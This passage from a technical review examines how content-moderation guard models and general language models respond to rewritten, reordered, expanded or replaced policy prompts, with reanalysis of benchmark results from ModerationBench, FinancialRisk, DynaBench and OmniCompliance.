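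Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on label descriptions, with no texts from the task. For each topic, the descriptions were the label's name, three related terms, a dictionary definition and the first sentence of its Wikipedia article. For sentiment, they were words such as "terrible", alone and in short sentences like "It was terrible". Average accuracy over nine datasets rose from 54.7% to 72.2% for the smaller version of RoBERTa and from 58.8% to 77.7% for the larger one.

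After training, the choice of pattern also mattered less. On IMDB film reviews, the standard deviation of the larger model's accuracy across 14 patterns fell from 17.0 points to between 1.1 and 1.4, depending on the random seed. On news topics it fell less, from 7.8 points to between 4.6 and 6.4.

In another experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced the label words with meaningless ones, or deliberately matched them to the wrong labels, and then trained on the descriptions as before. Accuracy fell only slightly and stayed well above that of the untrained model with the right words. This suggests that the model became steadier because it had learned each label's meaning in training and relied less on the words in the prompt. As with self-training, an operator who changed a rule would have to train again, although writing the new descriptions takes only a few minutes.

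Goldzycher and Schneider started from their best wording and added information without any training. With that wording alone, the model flagged every HateCheck post that denounced hate speech, and it was right on only 7.7% of the abusive posts aimed at individuals for reasons other than membership of a protected group. A synonym for "hate speech" could not be relied on to add the missing conditions, which are that a post must target a protected group and must not be denouncing hate speech.

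They therefore added separate hypotheses to check whether the post concerned a protected group (for example, "This text is about women") and whether it supported the words it quoted. Accuracy rose to 78.5% on abuse of individuals and from 0% to 100% on denouncements that quote hate speech. It reached only 8.5% on denouncements without quotation marks, which the quotation check couldn't detect.

Overall accuracy on HateCheck rose by 7.9 points. Goldzycher and Schneider had designed the checks around errors on that test set, so the gain from 69.6% to 79.6% on ETHOS, a separate set of YouTube and Reddit comments, is better evidence. The checks also lowered accuracy on hateful posts that use slurs by 12.5 points, mostly because the check for a protected group wrongly classified some of them as not hateful.

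### Rewriting a whole policy

Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) tested rewrites of complete policy descriptions in *Policy-as-Prompt*. Moderators at a music platform labelled 2,115 playlist requests, and GPT-4o-mini, a small general model, sorted them into categories such as hate, self-harm and no violation. The study compared the original policy with five other versions: one with altered punctuation, one structured with bullet points, one concise, one verbose, and one written for human annotators.

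The structured version had the highest average accuracy over five runs, and the verbose version had the lowest. Switching between plain text, XML, YAML and JSON also changed accuracy. Larger models were still sensitive to these changes, but less so.

The altered-punctuation and concise versions had almost the same average accuracy, 78.90% and 78.97%. But their accuracy differed within individual categories, so they must have given different verdicts on some requests. Two prompts that are each right 79% of the time could disagree on up to 42% of items if they never got the same item wrong. An operator who compared only the averages would conclude that the edit had no effect.

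Some of the rewrites were not fully equivalent to the original policy. The original hate policy covers prompts that "incite" violence or hatred, while the verbose version covers the broader set of prompts that "have the potential to incite or provoke" it. The original list of protected traits ends with other characteristics "associated with systemic discrimination or marginalization", but the annotator version ends with "other similar traits". Weng and colleagues had annotators check each of their own rewrites for changes in scope, and would probably have rejected both of these.

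Palla and colleagues found that, even among the most capable models, accuracy on hate was about five points higher with the annotator version than with the structured one, although the overall averages were nearly equal. This is one of the clearest results, but it is ambiguous, because the models may have been sensitive to style or may have responded correctly to a slightly different rule. The altered-punctuation version avoids this ambiguity, since misplaced commas add no new condition, but its results also include whatever variation GPT-4o-mini shows when it receives the same prompt twice.

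### Changing the order of the clauses

Shuffling a list of independent rules is a cleaner test. It keeps every word and changes only the positions. (It would not be clean for a policy with phrases such as "except as stated above", or one in which earlier rules take priority.) Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, compared the original order of each policy list with reordered versions on GuardSet-X, a benchmark of policy violations:

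| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reordered | Verdicts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.70% | 67.07% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard-8B, a policy-configurable guard, had the highest accuracy with the rules in their original order and lost 7.4 points when the order changed. GuardReasoner-3B, a guard that writes out its reasoning, gained 6.4 points, but this doesn't show that it is robust. About a third of its verdicts depended on the order of the rules, and it happened to do poorly with the original order. Qwen3-4B, a general model, had almost the same accuracy whether or not the order changed when it reasoned before answering, but about 11% of its verdicts were inconsistent.

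Li and colleagues conclude from this test, and from another in which they removed the violated rule, that training DynaGuard on policies had weakened its ability to reason about them. The shuffling results support this only weakly. DynaGuard's verdicts were more consistent than those of Qwen3-4B without reasoning, even though its accuracy fell further. Most of the verdicts that changed must have gone from right to wrong, so the original order may have been helping it. Qwen3-4B also has half as many parameters as DynaGuard, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of training and size. The large standard deviations in consistency that Li and colleagues cite add no evidence, because for a yes-or-no measure they can be calculated from the averages.

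Even so, 7.4 points is a large loss from an edit that a policy team might make just to tidy a document. Inserting a new clause at the top of a list could therefore also change verdicts under the old clauses, even on content the new clause doesn't cover.

### Adding detail to a policy

Adding rules to a policy should change some verdicts. To measure how much, Majumdar and colleagues built ModerationBench for *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*. It contains four sets of 1,000 posts from Bluesky:

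| Set | How they chose the posts | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Sampled from all posts | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Already labelled by Bluesky's moderation service | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled, but similar to moderated posts | 34.6% |
| Safe | From verified organisations | 0% |

Two team members labelled each post, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. The team split Bluesky's policy into short label descriptions (242 words), the reasons and principles in its community guidelines (1,574 words) and detailed rules on what each label covers (1,198 words). Models received the label descriptions alone, with either of the other parts, or with both.

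Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use. The team derived many of the detailed rules from the documentation of Hive, the image classifier behind Bluesky's automatic labels, and a language model drafted the text. Some of these rules are exceptions, such as the one for "rude". The short description covers crude language, but the detailed version allows it unless it attacks a person or group.

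On random posts, models flagged the most when they had only the label descriptions. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved flagging and raised F1 by up to 25%. Adding the reasons and principles helped less consistently, and adding them to the detailed rules slightly increased flagging for some models. These results are for general models. A fixed-taxonomy guard model improved when given Bluesky's policy but still performed worse than its base model.

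Yet 95% of the verdicts of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, stayed the same across all four versions of the policy, as did 96% of those of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. These figures seem to contradict the large changes in flagging and F1, but they are compatible because so few random posts are violations. Out of 1,000 posts, only 27 break the rules. With the full policy, Gemma 4's precision of 0.42 and recall of 0.67 imply that it flagged about 43 posts, of which 18 were violations. The figures for labels alone below are invented to match the reported halving:

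| | Labels alone | Full policy |
|---|---|---|
| Posts flagged | 80 | 43 |
| Violations among them | 22 | 18 |
| Precision | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Recall | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| F1 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

If all 43 posts were among the original 80, only 37 verdicts changed and 96.3% stayed the same. But the number of flagged posts fell by almost half, and F1 rose by 25%. The more than 900 harmless posts that the model left unflagged both times make up nearly all of the 96.3% but don't count toward the other two measures.

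The stability figure was almost bound to be high. Even if the model had flagged 80 posts under one policy and 43 entirely different posts under the other, 87.7% of its verdicts would have matched. The share of flagged posts whose verdict changed is more informative. In the actual comparison, it was 37 out of 80, or 46%.

The gain in F1 suggests that the detailed rules brought the models closer to the human labels, but it doesn't show that the models would follow a change in policy. Majumdar and colleagues scored all four versions against the same human labels, so they treated the extra text as a clarification of one policy. Their annotators also had written guidance on borderline cases such as figurative violent language and political criticism. The label descriptions alone left out much of that guidance, and the detailed rules supplied some of it.

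It is also hard to tell which of the added rules mattered. When Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4 to quote the policy text it based its verdicts on for moderated posts, it quoted only half of the policy's 177 rules. Many of the unquoted rules had little to do with the posts, since the policy also covers matters such as copyright and ban evasion. Quotations given after a verdict are also weak evidence of what caused it.

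Palla and colleagues found a similar benefit from detail when they expanded their policies in stages. The hate policy, for example, grew from a one-sentence description to a version that named slurs, dehumanising statements and hate groups. Average accuracy across categories improved, though accuracy in individual categories went up and down. These staged versions added new information, whereas the verbose version that performed poorly used more words for roughly the same rule.

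### Examples and drafted policies

An operator can also add examples of past decisions. In ModerationBench, Majumdar and colleagues gave models the label descriptions and ten posts per label from Bluesky's moderation records, along with safe posts. On random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 did about as well with typical examples (F1 of 0.59) as with the full written policy (0.60).

The choice of examples strongly affected how often the models flagged harmless posts. Averaged over ten models, they flagged 13.6% of harmless random posts with typical examples, 17.2% with randomly chosen ones and 28.7% with those most similar to the post under review. Similar examples may have done worst because they surround a harmless post with violations that look like it. Examples also slow the models down. Even with typical ones, Gemma 4 was about 6.5 times slower than with the full policy.

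Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, compared examples with policies that a language model had drafted. Their system, Deep Policy Research, starts from a short definition of a category. It searches the web for borderline cases and existing guidance, turns the results into rules, removes duplicates and conflicts, and sorts the rules into sections. Wu and colleagues then gave the finished policy to two small general models and tested them on five categories from an OpenAI moderation dataset. The average F1 scores were:

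| Text in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 0.752 | 0.810 |
| Six random examples | 0.707 | 0.741 |
| Policy from OpenAI's general research agent | 0.776 | 0.800 |
| Policy from Deep Policy Research | 0.792 | 0.831 |

The six examples, three safe and three unsafe, worked less well than a bare definition for both models. The drafted policies helped most where a definition leaves more to judgement, such as harassment, where Qwen's F1 rose from 0.670 to 0.752. Scores fell slightly for Llama on sexual content (0.916 to 0.910) and for Qwen on hate (0.817 to 0.811), although Wu and colleagues report an improvement in every category.

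A second test shows that the results depend on what the added text contains. Wu and colleagues took a company's policy for online advertisements and removed or replaced one section at a time, leaving the rest intact. Averaged over four sections, F1 was 0.68 with the section missing, 0.69 with a one-sentence version, 0.75 with a drafted version and 0.85 with the original written by experts.

Most of the remaining gap came from the section on financial claims, where the drafted version scored 0.597, the experts' version 0.833, and the one-sentence version 0.553. That section relies on the company's own compliance language and fine distinctions between disclaimers, which a web search is unlikely to find. The drafted version scored within about 0.01 of the experts' version on exploitative advertisements, where public guidance is plentiful.

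## Do safety classifiers trained on one set of categories work under another?

A safety classifier trained on a fixed set of categories usually keeps working when an operator replaces the categories in its prompt, but a general instruction-following model given the same categories often catches more violations. The new rules may not be the cause of this difference, because most tests changed the subject matter along with the rules, and many safety classifiers also flag less than general models under familiar rules.

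### The 2023 claim

When Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, Inan and colleagues presented its editable prompt as a way to apply a new policy without retraining. Their main evidence came from 1,680 texts labelled under OpenAI's moderation categories. Llama Guard was trained on six Meta categories, which differ from OpenAI's. For example, Meta's had no specific guidance on harassment.

Inan and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Like AUROC, AUPRC doesn't require choosing a threshold, and a perfect score is 1.

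| Classifier | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard, no adaptation | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard, OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard, OpenAI's categories with descriptions and examples | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's own moderation classifier | 0.856 |

Llama Guard nearly matched a classifier that OpenAI had built for its own categories, and it did better once the prompt included two to four examples per category. But adding OpenAI's categories to the prompt without examples raised the score by only 0.010. Llama Guard's training categories cover much of the same content as OpenAI's, so a model that ignored the new categories would have looked almost as adaptable.

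The test also counted only whether a text was unsafe under any category. Scores were lower when Inan and colleagues asked about one category at a time, partly because Llama Guard's taxonomy didn't separate violence, hate, and hate that calls for violence.

The comparison between Llama Guard and Llama 2, the model it was trained from, was even less informative. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.626. Llama 2 got zero because it never answered in the required format. This was the pretrained version, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Later general models can answer in the required format, so an operator can now give the policy directly to one of them instead of using Llama Guard.

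### Five guards and five general models

Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) tested that alternative in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* by comparing five guard models with general models from the same families on one familiar policy and one unfamiliar one.

The familiar policy came from Aegis 2.0, a set of nearly 2,000 test prompts with 12 categories such as violence, controlled substances and profanity. The unfamiliar one came from FinancialRisk, a set of 2,333 prompts with eight categories, including financial misconduct and disclosure of confidential information. People probing chatbots for weaknesses in financial settings had developed these categories. For each dataset, Liu and colleagues put that dataset's categories and definitions in the prompt and asked whether the user's message was unsafe. The F1 scores were:

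| Guard | Aegis: guard | Aegis: general model | FinancialRisk: guard | FinancialRisk: general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Four of the five guards did at least as well as the general model on Aegis, but four did worse on FinancialRisk. Llama Guard 3 8B fell from 0.77 to 0.65, while its general counterpart fell only from 0.83 to 0.81. IBM's Granite Guardian lost just 0.02, so a large drop isn't inevitable.

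Llama Guard 3 1B is the exception, but the general 1B model it beat was a weak baseline. The general model caught 98% of the violations on FinancialRisk with a precision of only 0.38, which suggests that it flagged nearly everything. It also flagged 95% and 99% of the prompts in two other datasets, which contain only unsafe prompts.

Only some of these pairs show a model before and after safety training. ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian come from the instruction-following models in the comparison, but Llama Guard 3 doesn't. Meta fine-tuned the larger version from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, according to its documentation, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, and Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* gives a similar origin for the smaller one. The general Llama models therefore had instruction training that the guards never received, so safety training can't have removed an ability that came from it. The three pairs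 that do show a model before and after safety training still have gaps on FinancialRisk, of 0.16, 0.10 and 0.03.

Aegis is also only loosely "familiar." Its categories come largely from the hazard list of MLCommons, an industry consortium, and Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on that list. But ShieldGemma covers only four types of harm, and IBM trained Granite Guardian on risks from its own catalogue. Both models did well on Aegis, although some of its categories were presumably new to them.

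Llama Guard 3 8B caught 68% of prompts in a dataset of 900 that violate principles of medical ethics, and 61% in a dataset of 4,395 that violate categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. It caught 66% of violations on Aegis. Its recall therefore hardly depended on whether the policy was familiar, though some of the prompts in the first two datasets may be easier to recognise as harmful. Those two datasets contain no safe prompts, so they can't be used to measure false alarms.

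### Which violations the guards missed

Liu and colleagues broke down the missed violations on FinancialRisk by category. The table gives the percentage that each model missed.

| Category | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 1B | ShieldGemma 9B | Granite Guardian 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services impartiality | 63 | 52 | 32 | 74 | 39 |
| Confidential disclosure | 61 | 61 | 74 | 27 | 30 |
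| Counterfactual narrative | 74 | 59 | 41 | 49 | 29 |
| Defamation | 47 | 49 | 69 | 16 | 0 |
| Inappropriate language | 73 | 65 | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| Financial services misconduct | 29 | 34 | 25 | 10 | 2 |
| Personal information | 23 | 25 | 27 | 9 | 13 |
| Social media headline risk | 20 | 18 | 18 | 5 | 1 |

They conclude that guards perform worst on the categories that differ most from those seen in training. The categories in the first three rows are the least like the MLCommons hazards, and on average the models missed the most violations there. But the general model also missed the most violations in those rows, so these categories are probably hard for any model, whatever its training.

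Subtracting the general model's misses gives a different ranking. Llama Guard 3 8B trailed the general model most on inappropriate language, by 73 percentage points, followed by defamation (47) and counterfactual narrative (45). The first two have little to do with finance. The MLCommons list has no category for profanity, so the gap on inappropriate language is consistent with Llama Guard 3 still applying the categories it was trained on. But the list does include defamation, so Llama Guard 3 may have applied the MLCommons definition where FinancialRisk's differs, or it may just be poor at recognising defamation.

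Results on Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 requests that chatbots should refuse, also show that a classifier can miss many requests in a familiar category. Llama Guard 3 8B missed only 8% of the requests for help with illegal activity, but it missed 74% of those involving hate speech and 71% of those involving adult content, even though hate and sexual content are also on the MLCommons list. The general model missed 9% of the hate speech requests and 0% of the adult content requests.

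### Two newer guards on Bluesky posts

Llama Guard 4 is a guard for text and images with a fixed taxonomy, while Shieldstral can be configured with different policies. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tested both on ModerationBench, the collection of Bluesky posts described earlier. Llama Guard 4 classified the posts once under its own categories and once under Bluesky's policy. The last row, added for comparison, is calculated from the share of violations in each set.

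| Model and policy | Random posts: flagged | Random posts: F1 | Near-moderated posts: F1 | Moderated posts: F1 | Safe posts: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own policy | 11.5% | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's | 7.5% | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 4.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout (general), Bluesky's | 6.7% | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 2.0% |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's | 34.2% | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 7.3% |
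| Mistral (general), Bluesky's | 9.7% | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.6% |
| Flag everything | 100% | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 100% |

Majumdar and colleagues emphasise the gap between Llama Guard 4's score of 0.14 on random posts and Llama 4 Scout's 0.44. That comparison is unfair to Llama Guard 4, because human annotators labelled the posts under Bluesky's policy. If Llama Guard 4 correctly passes a rude post under Meta's categories, the benchmark counts that decision as an error. When both prompts contain Bluesky's policy, Llama Guard 4 scores 0.24 and Llama 4 Scout scores 0.44.

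Those scores also depend on only about 27 violations, and the reported recall figures are more consistent with a total of 24. Llama Guard 4 caught about 12 of them and Llama 4 Scout about 20. Replacing a few posts could have changed the F1 scores considerably.

The near-moderated set is more reliable, with almost 350 violations. On that set, the two models had nearly the same precision, 0.66 and 0.65, but Llama Guard 4 caught 52% of violations and Llama 4 Scout caught 93%. High scores on the moderated set mean little because a model could get 0.91 by flagging every post, but Llama Guard 4 scored well below that.

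Llama Guard 4 differs from its base model, Llama 4 Scout, in size as well as safety training. According to NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b*, Meta made the guard by removing parts of Scout, leaving 12 billion parameters. The benchmark therefore can't separate the effect of removing those parts from the effect of training on Meta's categories.

The comparison for Shieldstral is weaker still, because neither available baseline is an instruction-following model of its own size. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard built on the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3B. The only general instruction-tuned Mistral model that Majumdar and colleagues list has 24 billion parameters. Calvi and colleagues tested Ministral 3B without safety training, and it never flagged anything, so its F1 was zero. But that model had only been pretrained, like the Llama 2 that Inan and colleagues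 tested.

Shieldstral's 34% flagging rate on random posts is a real problem for an operator, whatever model it is compared with. Part of the explanation is that Majumdar and colleagues flagged a post if the score for any of the ten harm labels reached 0.5. If each label had a 4% chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, ten labels would wrongly flag about a third of harmless posts:

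$$1-(1-0.04)^{10}\approx 0.34$$

This also helps explain how Shieldstral could get an F1 of 0.913 in Calvi and colleagues' test of new categories, which asks about one category at a time and has a far higher share of violations than ordinary posts do. On the random Bluesky posts, Shieldstral caught 96% of violations but flagged roughly a third of harmless posts, and its F1 was 0.13. With the same two rates on a test where half the items are violations, its F1 would be about 0.84. An operator who expects few violations should therefore check the false-alarm rate on ordinary content before relying on a benchmark F1.

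### New subject matter or new rules?

Suppose the gaming forum gives its original ban on discussing cheating software to a guard trained to detect hate speech and violence. Both the subject and the rule are new to the guard. When the forum later narrows the ban to links, only the rule changes. The guard could fail on the original ban because it knows little about aimbots, even if it follows instructions well.

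As in the first case, FinancialRisk differs from Aegis in both its prompts and its rules, so we can't attribute the fall in a guard's score to the rules alone. The general models are a partial control because they classified the same prompts under the same definitions and mostly kept their scores. FinancialRisk is therefore probably not just a harder dataset. But training on general harms could have made the guards worse at classifying financial content under any rule, and comparing them with the general models would not detect that.

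The two tests of Llama Guard 4 on Bluesky use the same posts and differ only in the policy. Replacing Meta's categories with Bluesky's cut false alarms on safe posts from 15.3% to 4.5% and raised F1 on all three sets that contain violations, so Llama Guard 4 does use the policy in its prompt. The benefit was larger than the 0.010 that Inan and colleagues found in 2023, though the measures differ and Bluesky's policy probably differs more from Meta's than OpenAI's did.

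Llama Guard 4 still missed many violations that Bluesky's policy spells out. Majumdar and colleagues examined its disagreements with Llama 4 Scout and found that Llama Guard 4 often passed targeted insults and profanity that the policy classes as rude. It also passed some nudity as not explicit enough, although Bluesky's definition covers non-sexual nudity.

Rude language is a useful case because recognising it requires no specialist knowledge. Llama Guard 3 had the same weakness on FinancialRisk, where the 1B version missed 65% of inappropriate language. Liu and colleagues also trained a general Llama model of the same size on Aegis, which has a profanity category, and that model missed only 11%. It missed more impartiality violations than Llama Guard 3 1B did (92% against 52%), so its better result on inappropriate language wasn't just due to flagging more text. Both models had FinancialRisk's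 definitions in their prompts, but their training categories seem to have affected which definitions they applied well. The training texts also differed, so the categories may not be the whole explanation.

A cleaner test would have correct labels for the same posts under both policies, as Song and colleagues' benchmark does for images. ModerationBench has labels only under Bluesky's policy, so it can show that Llama Guard 4 missed a violation of the new policy, but not whether the model had judged the same post correctly under the old one.

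### Overfitting or caution?

Liu and colleagues suggest that guards overfit to the policies they are trained on, learning patterns specific to those categories rather than how to apply whatever definitions they receive. A simpler possibility is that safety training makes a guard less likely to flag anything. It would then miss more violations under any policy, and lowering its threshold might fix much of the problem.

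Caution clearly explains part of the gap on FinancialRisk, since most of these guards also had lower recall than their general counterparts under familiar rules. On Aegis, Llama Guard 3 8B had a recall of 0.66, compared with 0.90 for the general model, partly offset by higher precision (0.93 against 0.77). Both ShieldGemma models showed the same pattern. Only Granite Guardian had higher recall than its general counterpart.

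But the recall gap was wider on FinancialRisk for every pair. For Llama Guard 3 8B it grew from 24 to 28 percentage points, and for ShieldGemma 2B from 10 to 24. Granite Guardian went from 8 points ahead of its base model to 6 behind. A fixed degree of caution wouldn't obviously produce this pattern, although a threshold that suits one dataset can be too high for another.

Precision and recall together show how much a lower threshold could help. If recall is $R$ and precision is $P$, a model raises $100R(1/P-1)$ false alarms for every 100 violations in the dataset. On FinancialRisk this gives:

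| Guard | Guard: caught | Guard: false alarms | General model: caught | General model: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 58 | 42 | 98 | 160 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 55 | 14 | 83 | 22 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48 | 0 | 72 | 5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 63 | 18 | 79 | 17 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 74 | 3 | 80 | 4 |

Lowering a threshold can only add flags. ShieldGemma 2B could plausibly match its base model this way, since it has almost no false alarms and has room for a few more. Granite Guardian needs only a small change. Llama Guard 3 8B would have to catch 28 more violations with only eight more false alarms, which would require it to score the missed violations well above most harmless prompts. ShieldGemma 9B would have to catch 16 more with practically no new false alarms, so an overly high threshold alone is unlikely to explain its results.

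Another way to look for overfitting is to test how well models name the violated category. On FinancialRisk, four of the five guards had a higher F1 on this task than their general counterparts, although Liu and colleagues write that general models consistently outperform guards on unfamiliar policies. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 0.53 against its counterpart's 0.50, and ShieldGemma 2B scored 0.44 against 0.19. The exception was Granite Guardian (0.25 against 0.43), which assigned far too many categories. On Do-Not-Answer, all five general models scored higher than their guard counterparts.

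Llama Guard 3 8B also had a precision of 0.74 when naming financial categories, compared with 0.41 for the general model. Llama Guard outputs a category's number from the list in the prompt, and the same number means something different in another policy. A model that ignored the new list could hardly have picked the right numbers so often. Llama Guard missed many violations, but when it flagged one, it usually matched it to the right category in the new policy.

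The clearest evidence of overfitting comes from the models that Liu and colleagues trained themselves. As a baseline for Augmented Policy Training, their method for making guards adapt better, they trained Gemma 2 2B on Aegis with the same list of categories throughout. This raised its F1 for naming categories from 0.48 to 0.80 on Aegis but lowered it from 0.19 to 0.01 on FinancialRisk. F1 also fell from 0.29 to 0.13 on another dataset whose categories largely overlap with those of Aegis, so unfamiliar subject matter can't be the only cause.

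The same model's safe-or-unsafe verdicts changed much less. On FinancialRisk, F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.75, as recall fell from 0.72 to 0.61 and precision rose from 0.93 to 0.97. An operator who checked only these verdicts would have seen that the model had become somewhat more cautious about flagging prompts, but not that it could no longer match violations to the new categories.

In 2023, Inan and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of overfitting in Llama Guard by deleting categories from some training prompts and shuffling the category numbers so that the model couldn't memorise them. If Meta did the same for Llama Guard 3, that may explain why the 8B version named categories about as well on FinancialRisk as on Aegis. However, neither step sets a suitable threshold for a new policy.

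## Does the classifier's verdict depend on the rule it was given?

Many safety classifiers keep flagging a text after researchers remove or replace the rule the text broke. General-purpose models follow such changes more often, particularly when they write out their reasoning before answering, but even the better ones miss many of them. The apparent severity of the problem also depends on the test, because a classifier can pass or fail some tests without using the rule.

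The tests in question are counterfactual policy tests. They hold the content fixed, change the policy so that the right verdict changes, and check whether the classifier's verdict changes too. Suppose the gaming forum bans links to cheating software, and a post on its PC board links to an aimbot. The forum could change the policy in ways that demand more or less of a classifier:

| Change to the policy | Example | How a classifier could pass without applying the rule |
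|---|---|---|
| Remove the violated clause | Delete the ban on links | Flag a post only if the policy mentions its subject |
| Replace the ban with a permission | "Posts may link to cheating software" | Flag less whenever the policy sounds permissive |
| Exchange two conditions | Change "banned on the PC board, allowed on the console board" to the reverse | No easy way, if the test also includes a post from the console board |

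### Removing the clause that a text breaks

Li and colleagues tried clause removal on the general model Qwen3-4B and the policy-configurable guard DynaGuard-8B. For each violating conversation, they deleted only the rules it broke, so the right verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B's verdict changed to safe in 64% of cases without written reasoning and 82% with it. DynaGuard-8B's verdict changed in only 36%.

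Li and colleagues don't say whether these rates include conversations the model had already called safe before the deletion. If the rates include them, a lenient model could score well even if the deletion changed none of its verdicts.

Their other figures help to settle this. The F1 scores they report alongside the test match those for their modified version of DynaBench, a benchmark that gives each conversation its own list of rules, 13.8 on average. If a model has accuracy $A$ and F1 score $F$, correctly flagged violations make up this share of all items:

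$$\frac{F(1-A)}{2(1-F)}$$

Qwen3-4B's accuracy of 0.6305 and F1 of 0.2688 imply that the violations it correctly flagged made up 6.8% of the modified set. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* reports that the released benchmark has 543 conversations, 49% of them violations. Li and colleagues turned 30% of those violations into safe items, so about 34% of the modified set should be violations. Qwen3-4B therefore caught only about a fifth of them.

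The 64% fits changed verdicts as a share of the conversations that Qwen3-4B had flagged at first, which is the fair way to calculate it. If it instead included every violating conversation that ended up labelled safe, it should have been about 80% even if the deletions had no effect, because the model had already passed about that many. If it meant changed verdicts as a share of all violating conversations, it couldn't have exceeded about 20%, because the model had flagged only about that many to begin with.

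On that reading, Qwen3-4B's rate comes from fewer than 40 conversations and DynaGuard-8B's from about 100. Sampling error alone probably can't explain a gap of 28 points, but the two models flagged different conversations. Because Qwen3-4B flagged so few, they may have been the clearest violations, where the deleted rule mattered most. A fairer comparison would use only conversations that both models flagged.

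Overall accuracy does reward leniency in this kind of test. A classifier that passes everything would be right on about 51% of the original DynaBench and about 66% of the modified version, because removing rules makes more of the items safe. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 56.9% to 63.1%, while that of DynaGuard-4B, a smaller version of the guard, fell from 71.8% to 59.5%. (The modified version also shuffles half of the rule lists, which may account for some of DynaGuard's loss.)

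With the entire policy deleted, all three models called nearly everything safe, and F1 fell below 6%. DynaGuard-8B's verdicts therefore depend on having a policy, but most of its flags remained when only the violated rules were deleted. Deleting the whole policy makes the model seem to follow specific rules more closely than it does.

Some of the remaining flags could be correct, because one of the dozen other rules still in the prompt may cover the conversation even though the benchmark doesn't list that rule as violated. And a classifier that passes the test may only be matching subjects. If the forum deletes its clause on cheating software, a classifier can label the aimbot post correctly by detecting that the policy doesn't mention cheating, without interpreting what the clause prohibited.

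### Deleting or replacing the whole rule

The broadest evidence on rule blindness comes from *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, an audit of guard models and activation probes. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal numbers, or activations, while the model processes a text. The audit built a simple probe by averaging the activations for texts that comply with a rule, subtracting the average for texts that violate it, and scaling the difference to get a direction $d$. A new text with activations $a$ gets the score $a \cdot d$, and a higher score means the text looks more compliant.

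They tested the probe on OmniCompliance, a collection of cases in 20 domains such as data protection, health privacy, finance and platform policy. Each case contains a rule and a scenario. The auditors removed a third field that gave the outcome in words, such as a fine for privacy violations. They then deleted the rules, shuffled them among cases in the same domain or replaced them with rules from another domain, and compared the results with those of a word-frequency classifier:

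| Text given to the detector | Probe: AUROC | Domains with a significant drop | Word-frequency classifier: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule and scenario | 0.952 | – | 0.896 |
| Scenario only | 0.955 | 0 of 20 | 0.931 |
| Shuffled rule and scenario | 0.955 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Rule from another domain and scenario | 0.955 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Correct rule only | 0.563 | 19 of 20 | 0.588 |

The probe did just as well without the rule, and no better with the right rule than with one from another field of law. Removing the scenario made it almost useless. The result held on four larger models from two families, where deleting the rule lowered the average AUROC by at most 0.0035. It also held on a benchmark that uses real professional codes from finance, law and medicine.

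But the auditors refitted the probe from scratch for each row of the table, keeping the original labels. Irrelevant rules don't help predict those labels, so a probe fitted to texts with such rules will probably learn to ignore them. The table therefore shows that a detector can get the right answers on OmniCompliance without the rule, but not what a finished guard would do if an operator edited its policy.

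The audit provides less evidence on that point than its number of guards suggests, because Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard are fixed-taxonomy guards that, according to the auditors, never received the rule. Deleting it therefore couldn't have changed their verdicts. Operators still need to know that such guards won't enforce a custom rule, but this failure isn't evidence about guards that do receive one.

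Li and colleagues' Latent Policy Guard (LPG), a 4-billion-parameter model, does receive the rule. On DynaBench, it had an AUROC of 0.681 with the correct policy, 0.687 with a policy from an unrelated case and 0.913 with no policy. The score without a policy may be higher only because LPG had room for just 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so a long policy pushed out part of the conversation. The correct policy gave LPG no advantage over the unrelated one, which is a more informative comparison because both policies took up space.

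### Benchmarks that a word count can solve

Whether a detector can do well without the rule depends on the benchmark. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* ran a word-frequency baseline on seven benchmarks to find out how many make this possible. The method, TF-IDF, counts the words in each text and gives more weight to words that are rare across the collection. A simple classifier then learns from labelled examples which words go with violations. It has no information about word order and can't work out what a rule requires.

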